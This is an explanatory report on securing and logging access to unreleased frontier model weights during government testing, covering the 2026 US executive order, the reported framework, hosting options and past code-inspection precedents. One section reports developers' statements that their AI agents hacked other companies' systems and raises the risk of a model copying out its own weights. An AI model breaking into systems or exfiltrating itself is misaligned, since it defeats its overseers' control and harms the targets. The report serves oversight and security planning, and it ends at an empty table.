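# Access logging and secure custody of frontier model weights during government evaluation

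## What a government receives when it tests an unreleased model

Secure custody and access logging help keep unauthorized people from obtaining an unreleased AI model while a government tests it. Since 2023, a few governments have run offices that examine the most capable models before public release, mostly to learn whether a model would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. This testing creates its own risk because, for days or weeks, people outside the developer (the company that trained the model) can use a system that hardly anyone has seen, often with some of its safety features off. In principle, they could hold a complete copy of it. How much needs protecting depends on what the developer gives them.

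### The testing bodies

Four bodies come up throughout:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks; until autumn 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts.
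- The US National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence, has a director who decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.
- The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no regulatory powers but works closely with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes.
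- The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

In May 2026 CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, and announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones, as The Decoder noted in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements are voluntary. (White House officials later told the centre to take the announcement down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but copies of the text survive.)

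The American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026. In July, Transformer had put the budget gap at almost six to one and reported that the British side had more than three times the staff. Either figure raises a practical question about custody, because while it kept a copy of a company's model, an office this small would have to do much of the security work that a large AI company does.

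### Weights, and why nobody can take back a copy

A language model consists of a fairly standard program and a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. To run the finished model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of a server's graphics processors. The server converts the incoming text into numbers, uses the weights to compute the next fragment of text, and repeats. The operator doesn't need the training data or the huge cluster of machines used for training.

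The French company Mistral AI publishes the weights of several of its models for anyone to download, and its documentation gives a fair idea of how little it takes to run a large model once someone has the weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives a single command that starts Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, on one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. Cloud companies rent out such servers by the hour. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 675 gigabytes, and the eight processors have roughly 1,130 gigabytes of memory between them. At two bytes per parameter, which keeps more numerical precision, the weights fill 1,350 gigabytes and no longer fit. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* likewise advises using several servers for that format.

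Newer models are larger. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, which come to:

- 1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes
- 1.05 trillion × 2 bytes = 2.1 terabytes

A separate component for reading images has another 1.6 billion parameters and adds at most 3.2 gigabytes. The model routes each fragment of text to a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 52 billion parameters per fragment. This saves computation, but a thief would still need all the weights because different fragments use different sub-networks. The largest American developers do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so the Mistral figure is only a guide to scale. At that scale, the weights fit on one or two portable drives, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer 1.05 terabytes in about two hours and twenty minutes.

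Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Whoever has the copy can run it on private machines, where the developer can't monitor it or shut it off. They can also alter it. The criminal chatbot WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was a version of the openly available model GPT-J 6B that its maker claimed to have trained further on malware data. That case and several others here come from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. The paper, from a project supported by Google, covers private evaluators, not government regulators, but the things at risk are much the same.

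The closest precedent for a leak during outside testing is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta gave the model to approved external researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which people who download a file also pass it on. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta could not recall the weights after the leak.

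When an evaluator uses a model through an interface, the prompts go to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and only text comes back. If something goes wrong, the developer can stop the use by cancelling the account, but the user keeps the text already collected. OpenAI alleged in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had queried OpenAI's models on a large scale and trained its own models on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The alleged querying used an interface that OpenAI itself offered and involved no break-in. Even so, a developer that can cut off further use is in a far better position than one whose weights have leaked or been stolen.

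### What the developer may hand over

The materials differ a good deal in what a thief could do with them.

- An interface account lets evaluators send prompts and read replies, much as a paying customer would, only earlier. A thief with the password could use the model until somebody noticed, and could gather answers for distillation. The account is worth more if it also returns the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word, because these make an imitation easier to train. For a model that goes on sale in three weeks, an ordinary criminal gains little by stealing an early account. An attacker who wants a strong hacking tool before defenders have it gains more.
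- A reduced-safeguard version is a copy of the model with some refusals or filters removed. Evaluators need it because a refusal hides what they are trying to measure: if a model declines to write an attack program, the tester learns about its manners and nothing about its skill. CAISI said that developers "frequently" provide such versions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to give external evaluators versions without mitigations where appropriate. For a thief, an account on this version is a much better prize than an ordinary one, since it comes without the obstacles that the developer built for the public.
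- Internal documentation can cover training methods, data, the developer's own test results and the design of its security. It contains no working model. A competitor could still use it to save months of trial and error, and an intruder could use the security design to plan a break-in. Nobody can recall a leaked document any more than a leaked file of weights.
- The weights are worth the most. They give the thief the model itself, for unlimited and unobserved use, without the cost of training it.

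A developer can produce the reduced-safeguard version in two ways. Some safeguards are separate filters that block dangerous requests or replies, and the developer can turn them off for a single account without changing the model. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, and removing that behavior requires a different set of weights. Theft of either version's weights could give the thief a model with reduced safeguards. Even the public version's weights don't include the filters, which stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can try to train the refusals away, as the maker of WormGPT claimed to have retrained his model for crime.

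### Access and custody

Access means any ability to use or inspect a model, from sending it prompts to reading its weights. Custody means responsibility for holding a copy of the weights and for controlling who can reach it. An evaluator can have very deep access with no custody at all. It might study the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it works, or train the model further on its own examples, while every copy of the weights stays on the developer's machines. (How deep the access must go for a useful test is a separate dispute.)

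What each side must secure depends on whether the government receives the weights or only access to the model. If it has only access, it must protect the passwords, its staff's computers, the results and its own test questions, some of which may be secret. The developer continues to protect the weights, and it can monitor the evaluators' use and cut it off. The government objects that this arrangement sends its secret questions to a private company's servers.

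If the government takes custody of a copy, it also has to secure the storage, servers, backups, administrator access and eventual disposal of the disks. The developer can no longer see what happens to that copy or shut it down. The developer's original can still be stolen, so a second site adds to the total risk, and good security there can only limit how much.

Public statements often leave open which arrangement applies. CAISI said that its agreements "support testing in classified environments". Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so testers could not reach a developer's ordinary interface from them, and a copy of the model would presumably have to run inside. CAISI did not specify who would hold that copy. Executive Order 14409, as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, likewise provides for "access"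 for up to 30 days, which could mean anything from receiving a password to receiving the weights.

### Attackers, insiders and the model itself

A custody scheme has to protect the weights from outside attackers, insiders at the developer or the government, and the model itself when it acts as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps with little supervision.

Outside attackers include intelligence services, criminal groups and commercial rivals. They can bypass the developer's defences by attacking a trusted partner with weaker ones. In August 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and had used them to take large volumes of data. An evaluator with a live account on an unreleased model creates a similar risk, because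 attackers could steal its credentials and use them to reach the model.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice or because someone forces or tricks them. In one such case, US prosecutors in 2025 accused a former Google employee of economic espionage involving the hardware and software behind the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Developers already face this risk without government testing. Testing adds a second group of people who could misuse their access, and that group may extend beyond one office because CAISI said that evaluators from across government may take part.

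Hurel and colleagues treat accidents separately from deliberate attacks, and some of the real cases they describe are accidents. Besides the LLaMA leak, they describe an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning the company's AI open to anyone, though there is no evidence that anyone abused it. A similar oversight, such as leaving an evaluator's account active after the test had ended, would give an attacker an unmonitored way in.

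The third danger is the model itself. Hurel and colleagues mention model misbehaviour but concentrate on risks that people cause, a choice that was easier to defend in May 2026 than it is now. Since then, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. A government cyber test can create several of the conditions for such an incident, since the evaluators may ask the model to attack something, give it tools to do so, and use a version with fewer refusals. The computer that runs the model also holds the weights in its memory. The risk that a model would copy out its own weights is an inference from these reports of break-ins, but a custody scheme that assumed only human thieves would not protect against it.

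### One model, from offer to deletion

The White House has not published the testing framework it finalised in August 2026 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so this sequence is hypothetical and based on general security practice. A developer finishes a model and offers it to a government for testing a month before release. They agree on what the government will receive, where the model will run, who may use it and when the test ends. The developer then opens accounts on its own servers or, if the government will have custody, sends an encrypted copy of the weights, which the receiving staff check is complete and unaltered. Named evaluators receive credentials and run their tests, perhaps first on the ordinary version and then on one with reduced safeguards, while the system records who did what. They report their findings to the government and, as far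 as secrecy allows, to the developer, which may fix some of the problems and ask for another round. On the last day, the administrators close every account. If the government held a copy, they erase it and its backups and send the developer written confirmation. The developer can compare that confirmation with the access logs but cannot directly check that no other copy exists.

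## The United States review framework of 2026 and its known custody terms

In the United States, two documents set the rules for protecting a model while the government tests it. Executive Order 14409 is public and names the kinds of protection that should come with government access. The framework that officials completed in August 2026 should fill in the details, but the White House has kept it private. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

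### What the order provides

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and the White House published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under Section 3, the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to set up a review of advanced models. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which had been testing unreleased models since 2024. The three departments only had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI.

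Their first task was to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order does not define, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that a developer therefore has little chance of contesting the label.

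The second task was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

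The order counts the 30-day window back from the release to trusted partners, although people often describe it as 30 days before release. The public release may come later. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft, which Trump walked away from in May, had a 90-day window. The change cuts both the time for testing and the time in which something can leak by two thirds.

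The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't define any of them. Insider-risk requirements presumably mean vetting and monitoring the officials who can reach the model, and use requirements presumably limit what those officials may do with it. Section 3 doesn't mention logs, encryption, deletion or what happens to the government's access on day 31. Under a standard clause in Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If a model leaked from an agency, its developer would need a contract or another law, such as trade-secret law, to have a claim.

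WSGR Data Advisor writes that the early window gives the federal government a "pre-release copy" of the model. This is the law firm's interpretation and may prove right, but the order provides only for "access".

Government computers could accumulate a lot of sensitive material even without holding model weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The service, which advises Congress, also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of attack tests. Organizations other than the testers may also receive the models, because Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help other agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community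 banks get covered frontier models "where appropriate". The section does not specify whether that would happen before or after public release.

### The terms that Axios reported

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready by the deadline. The official also confirmed talks with industry, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Staff from the White House and the companies met on August 4 to review the final text. Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's contents, published the same day, reported the terms that this section mostly covers, citing "multiple sources briefed on meetings".

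Axios' *Scoop* of September 9, on incident reporting, said that companies had received a draft and sent back edits, and that the White House then presented the final version at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it. The participants have since been working largely from memory. The reported terms are therefore a journalist's summary of what sources recalled or heard about the document, and it would be a mistake to rely heavily on any single word. No outlet has reported which of the companies' edits made it into the final version.

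According to the August report, the models would be stored in high-security environments. Whoever stores a model normally holds its weights, so this is the best public hint that the framework would involve government custody. The hint is weak, because a developer that runs the model for evaluators in its own data center also stores it there. It is still unclear who would own the environment, who would administer it, whether it would be connected to the internet, and which security standard it would have to meet.

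The framework would also require detailed logs of who is accessing the models. Taken literally, this covers only identities, but a useful log would also record whether a person sent a prompt or copied a file. It is unclear from the reporting who would keep the logs and for how long, who would read them, and whether the developer would get a copy. The answers probably depend on where the model runs. A company that hosts the test on its own servers produces the logs itself and can spot odd behavior the same day. If an agency hosts the test, the company has to trust the agency's logs unless the framework gives the company a right to inspect them.

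The term about staff is the most ambiguous. Axios wrote that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models", but didn't specify whose employees. The term would be an ordinary protection against insiders if it covers government employees, but it would restrict a company's use of its own product if it covers the developer's. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Blaze and based on the Axios reporting, took it to mean the developer's employees. Government employees fit the order better, since it attaches insider-risk requirements to the government's access and doesn't regulate what a developer does internally. It would also be odd to test a model for problems while keeping away the engineers who could fix them. But this is an inference, and even the invited companies may not know. In the September report, sources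 still listed who has access to the models and who reviews them among the unanswered questions.

Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, so no single office would run it. This brings in more expertise, but it also creates more accounts for an attacker to steal and more people to vet. Offices that share a model may each assume that another is checking the logs. The public reporting doesn't identify an office with overall responsibility for safekeeping.

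The framework excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights. It defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but sources told Axios that neither the capabilities nor the risks are clearly defined. One source described the definition as the government telling industry that you know when you're making a new frontier model. It is unclear how this definition fits with the order's classified threshold. Excluding open models makes sense for custody after release, when anyone can download the weights. Before release, however, their weights are as secret as any others, and a developer that let the government test them would apparently do so without the framework's protections.

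Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to public release as possible. Results from a late version apply more directly to what the public will use, and a leak at that point would erode less of the developer's lead. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, instead wants companies to disclose any system at or above the state of the art, as the classified benchmark defines it, whatever its stage of development. That would cover powerful models that a company uses internally and never sells. It would also bring the government into contact with models when their secrets are most valuable.

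The September report was mainly about another gap in the framework, the lack of a process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. A month later, Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither report mentions a matching duty for an agency that loses control of a model in its care.

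### The older route through CAISI

CAISI's agreements with developers are older than the framework and separate from it. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing since 2024. Their agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements provided no public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier company. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with agreements in May 2026.

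Some people thought this was enough. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, relayed a proposal that labs share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models had materially new capabilities, which would need no new law. Others wanted to make CAISI much stronger. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported in May that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked officials to withhold government contracts from companies that failed a security review. The order adopted neither approach and put the NSA director in charge of designation.

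CAISI itself had a turbulent year:

- In April it got a new director, who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since, AP reported.
- Also around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center: science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. This comes from The Information by way of Reuters, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
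- In June, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to the governance consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Members of Congress started asking about the silence in August.
- In the autumn it became CAISSI. The name follows a September directive, described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" in official language.
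- In October The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

AP reported on November 8 that, according to two former officials, the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

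An informal reporting line also complicates access control. A company that signed an agreement with a Commerce Department office knows less about who will see its model if the people running the tests answer to someone else. None of these reports makes clear whether the confidentiality terms extend to White House staff or whether officials who move would keep their credentials. A log can show which evaluator ran a test and when, but it won't show who asked for the test unless it also records who authorized it.

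### The NSA and the British institute

On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). He didn't say which companies were taking part in the testing program. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency's aims include acquiring the best AI technology faster. A presidential memorandum of June 5 similarly directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their professionals.

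The agency that decides which models need review also wants to use them. The hacking ability that puts a model over the threshold also makes it useful to an intelligence service. The order's "use" requirements are the natural place for a rule that lets evaluators test a model but not run operations with it, and disables their accounts when the test ends. Whether the framework contains such a rule isn't public.

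In September, a dispute arose over whether US testers should examine new models before UK AISI. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US testers had examined them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organizations. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

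On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, though neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented when Reuters asked. Testing in turn had some advantage for custody, since fewer people have access at any one time, but the better-funded institute had to wait, or in the case of Mythos 5.1 got no access. If both governments now test at once, each will have its own list of authorized people, and the developer may be the only party able to see both lists. Axios had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" under the framework.

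### Whether the scheme is voluntary

The framework is voluntary on paper. Section 3 bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed such a scheme without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. De Mooy likewise finds no statutory power to make companies hand over models, other than the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

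However, developers can't choose whether the NSA labels their model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that a company chooses whether to hand over access but can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor considers a model labeled as covered a strong candidate for export controls, whether or not its developer joined the program.

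The broader objection concerns government pressure on developers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

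Critics on both the right and the left saw this as a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the program de facto involuntary on the day of the OpenAI preview. Adam Conner made the same case from the left in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. But he wants Congress to define that power and require disclosure and access to the courts, because a president could otherwise secretly favor companies or partners.

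OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a government request changed a release, because it comes from the company itself. Both episodes took place before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of how the administration behaves, not of what the framework requires. They still affect custody because, however the order describes the program, a developer that expects trouble with its next release has much less bargaining power than one that can safely refuse to hand over its weights until it is satisfied with the storage and logging.

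The administration has since added another voluntary scheme. The White House accord of September commits its signatories to internal model evaluations, external audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3 to set dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

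| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for internal controls, including controls on models that access systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These duties apply to developers, and none of them covers how the government safeguards a model. But the auditors may become another group of outsiders with access to unreleased systems, and the published milestones set no security rules for them.

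### Whether the terms should be secret

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which the administration treats as unclassified. The White House official who confirmed the framework's completion told Axios that the administration did not have to share a text with everybody just because it was unclassified. That statement included no reason for withholding the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that Nvidia staff had also attended the August meetings.

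A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy better than the government did. He conceded that a secret approval process inspires little confidence and that nobody would accept one for drugs or cars. But he thought there wasn't much to hide yet, because the science of testing models is immature and no agency can certify a model as safe. He thought the review's real purpose was to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities, which any government would want to keep private.

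De Mooy would divide the material. For decades, she notes, export-control rules have published thresholds such as the bit length of encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She would do the same here:

- publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, and keep the tests secret;
- set a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power;
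- publish the criteria for early access, which roughly 100 organizations had by August;
- give developers a written explanation and an appeal;
- release yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what outcome.

The framework has also drawn complaints about competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Smaller companies can't prepare for storage or logging requirements they haven't seen.

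Semafor's argument applies to test methods and the capabilities that testers discover, but it is much less convincing for custody terms. An attacker would gain something from knowing where a server is or who holds the keys, but very little from knowing that two people must approve every copy or that the developer receives the logs each week. Secrecy may also weaken developers' protection. In a dispute over who had looked at a model, a developer without a copy of the framework or a separate written agreement would have to rely on its memory of a meeting.

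The text was still unreleased on September 10, according to CBS News, and on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). By December 4, the White House had not released it and no leaked copy had appeared.

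## Who hosts the model during the test

The reported US framework would keep models in high-security environments, but no public account identifies the host. Whoever operates the computers the model runs on usually holds the weights too, and can often read the evaluators' questions. Governments and developers have four main hosting options, which they can combine, for instance by running most tests on the developer's servers and only the classified ones elsewhere.

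### The developer serves the model over an interface

The developer loads the unreleased model onto its own servers, opens accounts for named evaluators and gives them an address where their software can send prompts. The evaluators work from their own offices. When the test ends, the developer closes the accounts.

When the developer hosts the model, only its own administrators can copy the weights. They can also read the evaluators' prompts, because the model processes them unencrypted. A contract can forbid administrators to read the prompts, but the evaluators would mostly have to trust the developer to comply.

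Neither side has to build much. Hurel and colleagues recommend interfaces limited to the agreed task, credentials that expire automatically, and reviews of query patterns to catch anyone trying to reconstruct the model. These reviews could cause friction in a government test, because an automated test may send thousands of similar prompts, just as distillation does. The developer therefore has a good reason to study traffic that the government would like to keep private.

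Some questions about weapons or military networks are classified, so an agency can't send them to a developer's ordinary commercial server. When the developer hosts the model, the evaluators also can't verify which model is answering. The developer might replace it with an improved version halfway through the test, for innocent reasons, and the earlier results would then describe a model that won't be released.

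### Evaluators work on the developer's premises

The evaluators can instead work at the developer's site, in a locked room and on the developer's computers, and leave with only the files that both sides have agreed to release. Hurel and colleagues list such "no-export environments" among their controls against model theft, along with session logs and security screening of personnel. The weights stay in the developer's custody, so the test doesn't require a copy elsewhere. If the developer agrees, the evaluators may still get much deeper access than an interface account would give them.

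The developer's administrators can copy the weights, as they could before the test. A visitor could also copy them if the visitor's account can read the weight files and the room has some way to get data out, so the developer has to prevent at least one of these. The developer can also read the prompts, and even without reading them it may work out from the tests what the government is worried about. A room accredited for classified work would help protect this information. Some defense contractors have such rooms on their own sites, but the rooms are expensive and their staff need clearances.

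This arrangement also requires many staff. CAISI has agreements with five developers, and its small budget could hardly support a resident team at each.

Private evaluators may be embedded in AI companies before government evaluators are. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who stay at a company for months would learn its systems far better than visitors on a 30-day review. They would also depend on the company for access and working conditions, so they might find it harder to deliver bad news. The pledges concern third parties, so they don't by themselves place government officials in either company.

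### Two precedents for inspecting a company's secret code

Governments have inspected secret software on a company's terms before. The most thorough example is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. Britain wanted to know whether equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, was safe to use in British telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the center and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could examine the source code (the human-readable instructions that programmers write). GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, guided the technical work, and its National Cyber Security Centre later took over that role.

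In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei's own employees were checking Huawei's products. The government kept the arrangement, gave GCHQ a larger part in senior appointments, and set up an oversight board in 2014. The board's annual reports seem independent of Huawei. In March 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. In one product, the center had found 70 complete copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, which makes it hard to confirm that a known flaw has been fixed in every copy. The National Cyber Security Centre did not think that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

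For years the center couldn't even confirm that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building software from that code didn't reliably give the same result twice. AI evaluators have a similar problem whenever the developer hosts the model, but it should be easier to solve. The developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weight files at the start of the test, and an inspector can check it again at release. If even one number in the files has changed, the fingerprint won't match. Someone the government trusts must see the fingerprint computed on the real files, and the check doesn't cover filters that run separately from the model.

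In 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions that cut Huawei off from chip suppliers, so the decision is little evidence of whether the inspections had worked.

Microsoft's Government Security Program is broader but shallower. Since 2003 it has let approved governments examine the source code of Windows and other products, largely to reassure them that the software contains no back doors. In 2014 Microsoft began opening Transparency Centers, starting with Redmond and Brussels, where officials can inspect code in a facility the company controls. The program is good evidence that a company can show its secrets to many governments while keeping custody of them, but the participating governments have published little about what they found, so there is only weak evidence that the visits uncover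 anything.

Neither precedent fully applies to AI models. Experts can learn a lot by reading source code on a screen, but almost nothing by reading a trillion weights. Evaluators have to run the model, often with tools and for days at a time, so a viewing room for AI would have to be equipped as a working laboratory.

### The government runs its own copy

In this option, the developer encrypts the weights and sends them to a government facility on a drive or over a secure link. Staff there check the copy, decrypt it and load it onto the facility's servers. The facility would need accreditation, which is formal approval from a responsible authority to handle information at a given level of secrecy. The government then has custody. Its administrators can copy the weights, and the developer can't see the prompts unless the agency shares them.

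An agency that wants to host the model itself has to build a lot of infrastructure. Even at one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would leave under 80 gigabytes of memory free on a server with eight H200 processors. The text the model is processing also has to fit in that memory, so a serious test would need several servers even for one copy of the model. The agency may also need the developer's own serving software, which can itself be a valuable secret.

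CAISI may not be able to do this alone. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that CAISI lacked the technical staff and computing power of the large companies (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Tom's Hardware noted that in May CAISI also had no permanent legal standing, because none of the draft bills to grant it had passed. CAISI might therefore be reorganized next year, which makes it difficult to build a secure data center there.

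The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors under the executive order. These centers already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. The proposal is mainly meant as a check on the NSA, which both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation gives little attention to the drawback for custody, which is that each assessor would be another organization with access to the model or even a copy of it.

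The Energy Department also has a platform that takes in other organizations' models. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helped develop the Mjölnir testbed, where utilities, vendors and researchers upload models and attack them to see how easily they can be manipulated or made to leak information. Mjölnir serves the energy sector, and holding an unreleased model that foreign intelligence services want would need much stronger security.

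The developer has the most to lose here. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft. They also rate access to the computers that run the model as a high risk for stolen credentials and for access that continues after it should have ended, because access at that level is the hardest to detect and revoke. Their ratings are indicative and concern private evaluators, but an agency's administrators would have both kinds of access.

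The arrangement can also make the test less accurate. If the developer's filters stay on its own servers, the agency is testing only part of the product. If the developer fixes a problem during the review, it has to send another copy.

### A sealed environment

The last option tries to protect both sides' secrets. The developer supplies encrypted weights, and the evaluators supply encrypted questions. Both sides agree in advance on a program that puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. The program runs on hardware designed to hide its memory even from the machine's operator, an approach called confidential computing, and outputs only the agreed results.

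One of the two sides or a cloud company still has to own the building and pay for the electricity. If the design works, the owner can't read the weights or the test questions, and neither side can change the program without the other's consent.

CAISI has taken a step toward this. In March 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on evaluations that protect the information of both AI developers and data owners. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyze non-public information without seeing it or obtaining a copy. PySyft alone doesn't provide a sealed machine, because the information normally stays on its owner's server. NIST described the collaboration as research to inform voluntary standards, and the announcement doesn't show that CAISI has tested an unreleased frontier model this way.

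A sealed environment works best for a fixed list of questions whose answers a program can score. Cyber evaluations rarely fit that format, because evaluators want to see where the model got stuck, give it a better tool and try again. The developer must agree to release any additional information they see, and an output channel that lets too much through could leak the secrets the environment is supposed to protect. A hardware flaw would be worse, because it could expose both sides' secrets.

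| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can copy them | Who can read the prompts | What must be built | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
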